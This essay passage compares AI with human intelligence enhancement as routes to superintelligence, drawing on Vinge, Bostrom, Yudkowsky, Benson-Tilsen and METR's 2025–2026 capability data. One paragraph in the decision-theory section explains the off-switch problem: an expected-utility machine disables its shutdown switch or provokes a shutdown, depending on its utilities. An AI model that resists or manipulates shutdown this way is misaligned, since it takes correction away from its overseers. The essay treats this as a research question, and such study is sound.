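- Programmers who wanted to make the simulated person more intelligent would need to understand in detail how the brain produces intelligence.
- Evolution did not design the brain for upgrades, and even a change in its chemical balance can cause mental illness, so the person might not stay sane.

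He compared the plan to making a bird as big and fast as a Boeing 747 while keeping it alive at every stage, which he thought would be harder than building the 747.

The point about computing power is weaker than it appears, because powerful hardware lets someone run an AI program but does not supply the program, whereas an emulation takes its program from a brain. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends more on what researchers would learn from years of scans. The argument also does not apply to embryo selection, which needs neither a computer as powerful as a brain nor a theory of how brains work.

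Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had deliberately picked an extreme case. He argued mainly that milder methods were too weak or too slow. Caffeine or a drug might make some people smarter, but not much smarter than Einstein, so humanity would gain no new ability. He feared that biology would take too long and that regulators would refuse to approve experiments on people. He also pointed out that even geniuses need years to learn their field.

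He saw safety problems in both human enhancement and AI. He wrote that he did not have strong confidence that Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to benefit people, was easier or safer than human augmentation. He said he might switch jobs if someone found an easier, safer technique that was powerful enough to matter.

In the meantime, he refused to rely on a strategy that would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI, and he added that the reverse was also true. This explains why he kept working on AI and is a reason to have people working on both, but it doesn't support a field in which almost everyone works on AI.

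### Bostrom's ranking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ranked all five of his paths after examining each one.

| Path | Bostrom's judgment in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Might plausibly reach true superintelligence first, though nobody could say how far off it was |
| Whole brain emulation | Has some chance of being quickest, and a strong case for succeeding eventually |
| Biological enhancement | Clearly feasible, but gradual, and at best yields weak forms of superintelligence |
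| Brain-computer interfaces | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organizations | Might become weakly superintelligent in the long run, but more likely to help people solve problems gradually |

The ranking depends on whether the routes are compared by certainty or speed. Bostrom thought emulation needed mostly steady improvements in existing technology, such as better scanners and faster computers, while AI might need theoretical breakthroughs that could come at any time or not for decades. He still expected AI to come first, even if emulation advanced quickly, because researchers who had worked out part of the brain's design could use it in a brain-like AI before anyone had copied a whole brain. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about scans.

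Bostrom's judgment of biological enhancement also depends on his stricter definition of superintelligence. A single person well beyond the historical range of human intelligence would satisfy Vinge's definition, so enhancement might meet it before machines do and still never come close to meeting Bostrom's.

### Why Vinge disagreed

Vinge and the later authors disagreed most about how much an engineer has to understand. Vinge expected that only AI would require a theory of the mind, because amplification starts with a mind that already works. Yudkowsky used his bird comparison to argue that a working mind is little help, because nobody can redesign it without learning how it works. He also thought better hardware would make it easier to build AI by brute force, with techniques nobody fully understood.

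The training of large language models showed that Yudkowsky was closer to what happened on this point. Chalmers had also doubted that anyone would program an AI directly and listed machine learning among the likelier methods. But he thought that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than hardware and would take a long time.

The two sides also meant different things by amplification. Most of Vinge's proposals left the brain unaltered and gave it better software, displays and connections to other people, while Yudkowsky's main example was rebuilding the whole brain inside a computer. Vinge's kind is easier to begin, and billions of people now use some form of it. But the experience of human-computer teams in chess and medicine suggests it is doubtful that this kind can go far beyond human ability unless the computer does most of the thinking.

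Finally, Vinge did not hold his view very firmly, since his 1998 ranking of outcomes put intelligence amplification only in joint third place.

### The record to December 2026

The best-known measure of autonomous AI is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

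In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR colleagues (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached six hours by November 2026, but progress was faster. METR's report from that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person several working days, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The METR report also found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The newer figures come from a harder set of tasks, so the two reports are not exactly comparable.

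The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so an error of that size hardly affects a comparison with methods that take decades.

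Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it does not explain the rise since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

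The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work, since it tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

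Implants and genetics have advanced much more slowly than AI, so the forecast that autonomous AI would get ahead of both was right. The best speech implants are still slower than ordinary talking, and embryo screening can add at most a few IQ points to children who will not be adults until the 2040s.

#### Work that needs judgment

AI is still much weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

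Tests on real jobs give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam, who had questioned the self-improvement argument in 2010, made a more specific criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. He found that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon was growing more slowly than that, so the delay may be longer.

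These results matter for estimating when superhuman intelligence will arrive, but they do little to support the case that another route would get there first. An AI whose abilities lag its benchmark results by two or three years is still far ahead of biological enhancement, which has yet to produce anyone with intelligence outside the normal human range.

#### Machines that help improve machines

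According to the ceiling argument, AI would start to speed up its own development, and there is now some evidence of this. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

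Outsiders cannot fully check this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions, thought the report made full automation of AI research look closer but was less sure that an explosion would follow. He broke the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The second step could fail if researchers run short of chips for experiments. A doubling of speed without such a shortage counts against the strongest version of that worry, but the shortage might still come later. Davidson expected automation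 to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

People still take part in much of this research, so some of the acceleration also counts as intelligence amplification. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster, each with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model reached in about 4.4 hours the result that took the others eight. To the extent that better AI makes researchers more productive, Vinge's two approaches have advanced together, with most of the improvement coming from the machine.

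#### What AI's lead leaves open

AI is ahead partly because companies have put far more money and talent into it than anyone has put into implants or genetics, so its lead does not show that the other routes were never worth studying. Equal funding would not have closed the whole gap, because money cannot make children grow up faster, but it might have produced much better implants or a reliable way to make eggs from stem cells.

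The result also could not have guided anyone in 1993 or 2008. Suppose that in 2008 AI had an 80 percent chance of coming first and enhancement had a 20 percent chance. AI's success would fit those odds, but enhancement's 20 percent chance would still have justified a serious research program. Chalmers's dates in 2010 left even more room for such a program.

The lead also does not show that a single agent will dominate. A time horizon measures how well a model does a task, not how many such models will exist or whether one could overpower the rest. The two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index in late 2026 came from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. On the Remote Labor Index, though, Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether such a lead closes within months or keeps growing depends largely on the feedback loop that Davidson described, and he thought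 it "could go either way".

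## The argument about which route is safer

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, since it lets people take part in whatever comes next. After reviewing his proposals, he concluded that he could not show this. He was sure only that people should consider the proposals and that they might provide more options.

Vinge worried that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", as one of his informal reviewers had pointed out. He also worried that people had evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, although losers in the modern world can often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. An Internet that woke up along with all of humanity would avoid creating an elite, but he thought people might still see it as a nightmare.

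Because of his worry about evolution, Vinge suggested that a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". An AI has no ancestors that survived by killing their rivals, so it might have no urge to do the same. But evolution also gave people their affection for children and friends, and a mind without that history might lack this affection too. Today's language models, however, don't start from nothing, because they learn from human writing, which is full of both aggression and affection.

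### Starting with human values

Most AI risk writing takes the opposite view, that making people more intelligent is the safer route. A person who becomes more intelligent already has human values, whereas the builders of a machine must find a way to give it acceptable goals. When Yudkowsky worked on that problem in 2001, he expected AI psychology to differ from human psychology.

Bostrom made the comparison explicit in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 14*, from the online reading group on his book, he described four ways to get a superintelligence with acceptable motives:

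- Write the goals or rules directly into the machine.
- Give it modest goals that keep it within a narrow area, such as answering questions.
- Give it a procedure for working out what people would want.
- Start with a creature that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, which Bostrom called "augmentation".

The legal scholar John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, explained what can go wrong with the three methods for machines. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A superintelligence that followed this law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. Its designers could add an exception for comas, but they could not foresee every other case. A machine whose only goal was to give correct answers might seize vast resources to check them. A small mistake in a procedure for finding human values could also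 have terrible results.

An enhanced human would know without a definition of harm that a coma is the wrong answer. Current language models also get this right, because they have learned how people use the word "harm". The harder question is whether a trained machine cares what people mean, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not guarantee that it will.

If machines are more dangerous than enhanced people, researchers who want to prevent catastrophe have a reason to concentrate on machines even when both routes are equally likely. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if machines come first and 4 percent if enhanced people do. Machines then contribute 20 percentage points of risk and enhanced people contribute 2. Researchers who could cut either danger by a tenth would reduce the total risk ten times as much by working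 on machines.

The Singularity Institute also narrowed the subject through its definition of the Singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's self-improving machines and cites Vinge's essay for "the Singularity" as a later name for the same event. It states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from that event. Vinge's definition also covered enhanced people and networks, so the institute's version left out three of his routes before anyone had compared their dangers.

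The same figures also give a reason to study enhancement. If enhancement's chance of coming first rose from 50 to 60 percent, the total risk would fall from 22 to 18.4 percent. Anyone who believes enhanced people would be much safer than machines should therefore want enhanced people to arrive first, if that is possible.

### Enhancement as a remedy

Yudkowsky's view of enhanced people moved in this direction. In 1998 he thought the period when they lived alongside ordinary people would be the most dangerous part of the Singularity. By 2008 he was willing to consider working on human augmentation if someone found a safe and powerful method. A later interview with him on the podcast *The Trajectory* is titled "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway".

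Yudkowsky and Soares set out the proposal in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They want enhanced researchers to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making a superintelligent machine pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a solution exists but that present researchers are nowhere near it and cannot reliably tell when they have found one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had learned to make gold. Unlike an alchemist's mistake, they expect a mistake about superintelligence to kill everyone.

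The work therefore needs people who can get the answer right without first learning from a disaster. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from limited evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting success from clever ideas that would fail.

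Many AI researchers hope to give this job to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could tell whether its solution was safe. Ordinary people might be equally unable to check an enhanced researcher's solution, so the proposal to enhance researchers depends on trusting their motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned" because the most intelligent people share the basic social motives of everyone else.

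Yudkowsky and Soares also limit how far enhancement should go. The researchers would only have to become intelligent enough to design a vast superintelligence carefully instead of growing it through training. Someone more intelligent than Einstein or any other human would already be superhuman by Vinge's definition, so they are proposing a mild form of superhuman intelligence as preparation for a much stronger one.

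They call the plan very uncertain and want people to explore other approaches that do not rely on AI. A related page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, asks scientists, investors and regulators to get in touch. It suggests that enhanced people could help even without solving alignment, by designing better treaties and institutions. Faster progress in medicine and science would also weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. In April 2026, Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, invited researchers with relevant projects to apply for a grant round.

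The enhancement in these proposals is mostly biological. Vinge's hopes and fears about amplification mainly concerned networks and interfaces.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement

Benson-Tilsen gave a fuller defense in his 2025 essay, written as tsvibt. His first reason is partly deference to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on how to reduce the risk from AI. He then applies Bostrom's "reversal test" by asking whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. If it would not, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, making people more intelligent should help. He admits that this is not really a proof. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might do harm.

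His best argument is that good outcomes require more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He likewise expects a safe AI to be much harder to build than a dangerous one. People who just want a powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, while people who want a safe one may get only one attempt and have to work more from theory. He therefore thinks extra intelligence would help the people trying to build a safe AI more.

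This shows that safety work badly needs intelligence, but not that it would benefit the most from more of it. A large increase in talent can leave a very hard problem unsolved, even if it would be enough to solve an easier one quickly.

Benson-Tilsen also expects that a more intelligent population would want AI less. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify gambling on superhuman machines. He thinks more intelligent company leaders would also see the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth worries about a pandemic after the first thousand cases. Researchers would also find it hard to dismiss a warning from large numbers of people plainly more able than themselves.

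This assumes that very intelligent people will come to share his view of AI. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's follow-up essay, doubted that they would. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The estimate is probably too high, because it is based on a worldwide average of 100, but even half that number would leave the question of why so few work on the problem. Perhaps intelligence does little to improve people's judgment about what matters most, or many of these people have considered the danger and disagree about it. Either explanation weakens the hope that enhanced people would agree to stop.

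One objection is that many enhanced people would go into AI research. Benson-Tilsen replied in 2025 that steering talent elsewhere is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. This may be true in the long run, but the enhanced people would have to solve that problem before they made it worse by going into AI research themselves.

### Smarter people and faster AI

In the follow-up, Benson-Tilsen listed every reason he could think of why enhancement might raise the risk. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause". The most serious is that enhanced people might speed up AI more than they speed up the work of making it safe.

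He divides AI research into "red" research, which uses large, expensive training runs to scale up methods that already work, and "blue" research, which is the search for new ideas. Extremely intelligent people would probably help blue research most, because it is held back mainly by a lack of difficult ideas. Red research would benefit less directly, but its money and prestige could attract them.

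Regulation would benefit less than either. It depends on explaining the danger to the public and negotiating among officials with other priorities. Most of the people who must be persuaded are already alive, so enhancing children would not help them think faster.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks alignment research makes poorer use of new talent than capabilities research does. Engineers who want a more capable AI can run many experiments, see what works and combine the results. He believes the most important alignment problems will appear only in systems that do not exist yet, so current experiments reveal little about them. New researchers must also learn why earlier approaches failed before they can do anything useful, which makes it hard to divide the work among many people.

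Even speeding up alignment research as much as AI development might not be enough. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, the times fall to 10 and 20 years, and dangerous AI still comes first. For the solution to come first, they would have to speed up alignment by more than twice as much as AI.

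For this reason Yudkowsky and Soares insist that governments stop AI development first. They write that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI industry. The researchers would need years or decades to work while AI development was halted.

The ban would then have to hold while society produced unusually able people, some of whom might want to break it. Governments could find red research by its data centers, which need many chips and a great deal of power. Blue research can be done on ordinary computers, and the most gifted people would advance it more than they would red research. Benson-Tilsen compares the problem to tax evasion and pirated media, where people with enough skill escape enforcement. A ban could still delay research, but it would be least effective against blue research.

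He also worries that enhancement would raise IQ without raising wisdom. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster, he writes, unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between intelligence and wisdom, since an intelligent adult already has some self-control, but it is a fair warning about a program that selects for what tests measure.

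### Changing values and unequal access

The argument from human values assumes that people keep those values as they become more intelligent. Danaher pointed out that repeated enhancement might exaggerate a person's flaws and might corrupt even someone who started out kind. A superintelligent human might conclude that it is wrong to bring people into existence, and decide that humanity should end.

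A participant in *Superintelligence 14* added that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, so enhancing an emulated brain might too. The participant thought an engineered AI with years of testing would be a safer starting point, because its makers could trace its values. The argument resembles Vinge's suggestion about a creature built from nothing, but it is less persuasive for modern AI because engineers cannot simply read a trained model's values from its code.

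Vinge saw a related difficulty even in the best future he could imagine. A mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing or it would start to repeat itself. He asked what "fellow-feeling" it could have for the person it once was when it had become great enough. If it had little even for its former self, ordinary people could not count on its sympathy.

These worries are much stronger for a mind that changes enormously than for a child born with a better combination of human genes, who would grow up with a human brain and ordinary human relationships. The limit that Yudkowsky and Soares set therefore addresses much of the concern about changing values. But their enhanced researchers would eventually build a superintelligent machine, and although they would be abler than researchers today, they would still have to give it acceptable goals.

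Vinge's "sinister elite" is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear that the enhanced researchers will grab power. They think the danger is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it would be impractical and ethically fraught, so he does not rely on choosing the right people. This is also the only realistic assumption for methods that work on embryos, since nobody can tell whether an embryo will become an altruistic adult. But open access means that parents with reckless or selfish aims could use enhancement too.

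He argued in 2025 that wide access would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority, because everyone would become more capable. In the follow-up he considered what might happen if a large group benefited first. Its members might form a close community, share the same mistaken ideas about AI and do too little to correct one another. The first parents to use a controversial technology might also be unusually willing to ignore warnings and pass that attitude on.

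Commenters on *New cause area* (2026), in which Benson-Tilsen asked the effective altruism movement to support this work, raised similar concerns. One said he would not control how societies used the technology, and that a country with enhanced citizens might treat its neighbors as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others, but agreed that the technology had to be cheap and widely available. Another commenter feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans even more than unaligned AI, because people are driven by tribalism and emotion. This commenter proposed offering free enhancement to people who also accepted a moral improvement, but admitted that someone would have to decide what counted as one.

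### The wait for enhanced children

The most immediate objection to enhancement as a remedy is that it would take too long. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a defender of the idea estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method in five to ten years. A skeptic, who said he had not studied the question closely, guessed about 50 years because he expected researchers to wait until one slightly modified generation had grown up safely before attempting larger changes.

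If well-funded work begins in 2027 and takes five years, the first enhanced children are born in about 2033 and turn 20 in 2053. If it takes ten years and the children need to be 25 before they can do original research, they are ready in 2063.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, provides dates for comparison. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The group's new scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act, and in 2040 if they do. The group recommends the later date rather than predicting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries and much greater openness from AI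 companies.

| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence in *AI 2040* without government action | 2030 |
| Superintelligence in the earlier 2026 forecast | 2034 |
| Superintelligence in *AI 2040* with a slowdown | 2040 |
| First enhanced researchers, fast case | 2053 |
| First enhanced researchers, slower case | 2063 |
| Enhanced researchers, skeptic's guess | about 2076 |

Even in the fast case, the researchers would be 13 years too late for the slowed-down scenario. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, superintelligence would have to be delayed until 2063, 33 years after the scenario's default date, and the proposed slowdown would delay it by only ten years.

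AI forecasts are much less exact than these dates suggest. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in its earlier method, which used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows what time horizon that would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. The skeptic in the comments expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that, which puts superintelligence between about 2032 and 2056. The fast case would produce its first researchers only three years before the end of that range.

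In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen argued that nobody should be more than 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He agreed that a pause or slowdown was the top priority, but thought people would still need a way out of it. He estimated that if more funding made enhanced researchers available in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of catastrophe might fall by about one percentage point. For example, there might be a 5 percent chance that disaster would otherwise strike during those ten years, and a 20 percent chance that the researchers would prevent it.

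A reduction of that size would matter a great deal if the figures were right. But they depend on the world getting through the first 40 years without a superintelligent machine, and the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026 makes that less likely than it seemed when Benson-Tilsen wrote in March. Methods that work on adults would shorten the wait, but he expects less from them than from genetic changes before birth.

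## Institutions, methods and the association with eugenics

AI risk writing may have concentrated on machines partly for reasons other than arguments about speed and safety. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had founded an organization to build AI, and the mathematics they came to use describes a single decision-maker. Genetic enhancement also reminds people of eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who has children. Twentieth-century governments forcibly sterilized hundreds of thousands of people in its name. Any of these could have narrowed the subject without anyone arguing for it, and each leads to predictions about who would have written what, and when.

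### An institute founded to build AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute stated its purpose in tax filings until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an announcement that appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said more boldly that the Institute would "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass people.

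The founders therefore set out to build a machine, not to warn about one. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and he then wrote about the danger in his own project. If he had set out to build brain implants, he would probably have written about the dangers of implants.

Yudkowsky had chosen AI before the Institute existed, which counts against the Institute as the original cause. In September 1998 Finney pointed out that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seemed to come from people merging into a group mind, not from AI. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence enhancement was a "Slow Horizon", because enhanced people have to invent better technology and then use it on themselves, while an AI improves itself in one step. He thought the slower process was great for stories but expected AI in real life.

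Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed the Institute almost seven months before he helped to found it. In an appendix he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
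| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (scanning a mind into a computer) | 2040 |

By these figures, the re-engineered adults would arrive before AI, although being more rational would not necessarily make them superhuman. The headbands would arrive at the same time as AI. Yudkowsky still chose AI because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world, and he thought AI was relatively easy to invest in and speed up. He admitted that he was not explaining where most of the dates came from.

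At that time, he was not much influenced by the argument that enhanced people would be safer because they start with human values. He noted that some people would prefer a Singularity that came through uploading, but he doubted it mattered whether an adult mind had begun as "a baby human or a baby AI".

The evidence is mixed on whether the Institute kept this choice in place after Yudkowsky made it. In 2004 its public introduction, quoted in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), still listed brain enhancement and direct brain-computer links alongside AI. By 2010 its overview of the risks cited Vinge only for a later name for Good's intelligence explosion. Yet in the same overview Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended research on stable brain emulations and on better ways to combine expert opinions, which is closer to Vinge's group mind than to his awakened computer.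 Carl Shulman also wrote about embryo selection while working at the renamed institute, so its staff could still study biology despite its purpose.

Letters to donors or board minutes could show how much the Institute's purpose mattered. A record of the directors turning down work on enhancement because it fell outside the mission would strengthen the explanation considerably. The explanation is somewhat weaker because others had focused on AI earlier. Good wrote about self-improving machines 35 years before the Institute existed, and Vinge complained in 1993 that people who imagined superhuman intelligence usually imagined an AI project.

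### Mathematics for a single agent

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on catastrophic risk from AI, describe a change of method in the 2000s. Researchers moved from speculation to decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. In its standard form, an agent gives each outcome *o* a number U(*o*), called its utility, and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

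EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes.

Soares and colleagues used this model to study a machine with an off switch. Suppose the machine expects a utility of 10 from carrying on with its task. If its designers assign a utility of 2 to being switched off, it does better by disabling the switch. If they assign 15, it does better by provoking someone to press it. Setting both utilities at 10 also fails, because the machine could take a gamble with even chances of 20 and 0 and force a shutdown whenever it lost, which would give it an average of 15.

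The result is exact because there is one machine with one utility function, but a group may not have a utility function. Suppose three people rank three plans. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent those preferences, because it would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A network of millions of people could have the same problem.

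AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learner, also has a single agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent considers every program that might be producing what it observes and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The agent then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats any other people in its world as part of the environment.

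Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that computer chips run code in an almost perfectly predictable way, so researchers might be able to prove what an AI is trying to do, and that it will keep trying to do it through a million changes to its own code. Nobody can expect such a proof about a brain or a crowd. For anyone who thinks safety requires one, the awakened computer is the only one of Vinge's routes worth working on. The Institute later moved further in this direction, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its mission as "to develop formal tools" for designing and analyzing general-purpose AI.

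But mathematics for modeling several agents also existed. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the axioms behind expected utility in a book on game theory, the study of agents whose choices affect one another. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed game theory and economics among the tools for modeling AI risk. They also cited a 2004 paper in which Bostrom discussed how evolution might favor software minds that care only about reproducing, a danger that arises only in a population of minds.

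The timing also rules out these tools as the reason Yudkowsky preferred AI to the other routes. He had already favored AI for more than a year when, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he described a simple expected-value calculation for choosing between futures and said he had never used it directly. He wrote that any thinking that mathematics could capture was "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence".

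The tools better explain why the machine became a single agent with a goal. Yudkowsky's 2001 book on friendly AI is mainly about the design of one AI's goal system. Hanson, an economist used to thinking about markets, expected many AIs, as this explanation would predict. Bostrom fits it less well, because he already had doubts in 1998 about a world of competing agents. The clearest confirmation would be notes by someone who gave up modelling a superhuman network because the mathematics was too hard.

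Burden and colleagues add that AI researchers in general were adopting the same model of a rational agent, so AI risk authors did not invent it to suit their fears. Engineers train many systems to maximize expected reward, but people do not obviously maximize any utility function, so the model fits even one enhanced person badly.

By 2019 researchers were also openly debating the single-agent assumption, after Drexler proposed a system of many limited AI services. One reply was that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. Another was that a system trained to do a whole job usually outperforms one that people assemble from pieces, so companies would eventually build general agents anyway. The debate was about AI, and nobody in it defended Vinge's other routes.

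The chapter by Burden and colleagues is itself an example of how the subject had narrowed. They present Vinge as building on Good's self-improving machine and do not mention Vinge's other three routes. In their chapter, "IA" stands for "iterated amplification", a way of training AI on tasks that people have divided into parts small enough to check. A history of AI safety need not cover genes or implants, but a reader who first encountered Vinge there would not learn that he had written about them.

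### Whether eugenics put authors off biology

Authors who were already struggling to be taken seriously might have avoided genetic enhancement because of its history. They had some reason to; Robert Sparrow, for example, called a procedure like iterated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics". In 2008 Yudkowsky expected regulators to reject experiments on people, although he was writing about enhancement in general.

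Some researchers have written openly about biological enhancement despite its association with eugenics. Shulman and Bostrom published their estimates for embryo selection under their own names in 2014. Pearce's *Biointelligence Explosion*, which argues for a biological explosion, appeared in the same collection as the Institute's own overview. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave about eight pages to biological enhancement, four to brain-computer interfaces and two to networks. He probably would not have given the most space to genetics if he had feared the association with eugenics.

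Stigma also cannot explain why interfaces and networks faded from accounts of the danger, since neither has a history of forced sterilization. It can explain only why genetics lost attention, while slow progress and limited potential can explain why implants and all the biological methods did.

Stigma may still have affected particular people. A letter from an editor or funder advising an author to leave genetics out because of how it would look would confirm this for that author, but it would take many such letters to show that stigma explains the direction of a whole field.

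### Gebru and Torres on the movement's origins

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history. They think eugenics gave the movement its values rather than deterring it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a set of ideas rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

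"TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to exceed human limits. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, ran the email list where Vinge and Hanson debated the Singularity in 1998. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Longtermists give great weight to the far future.

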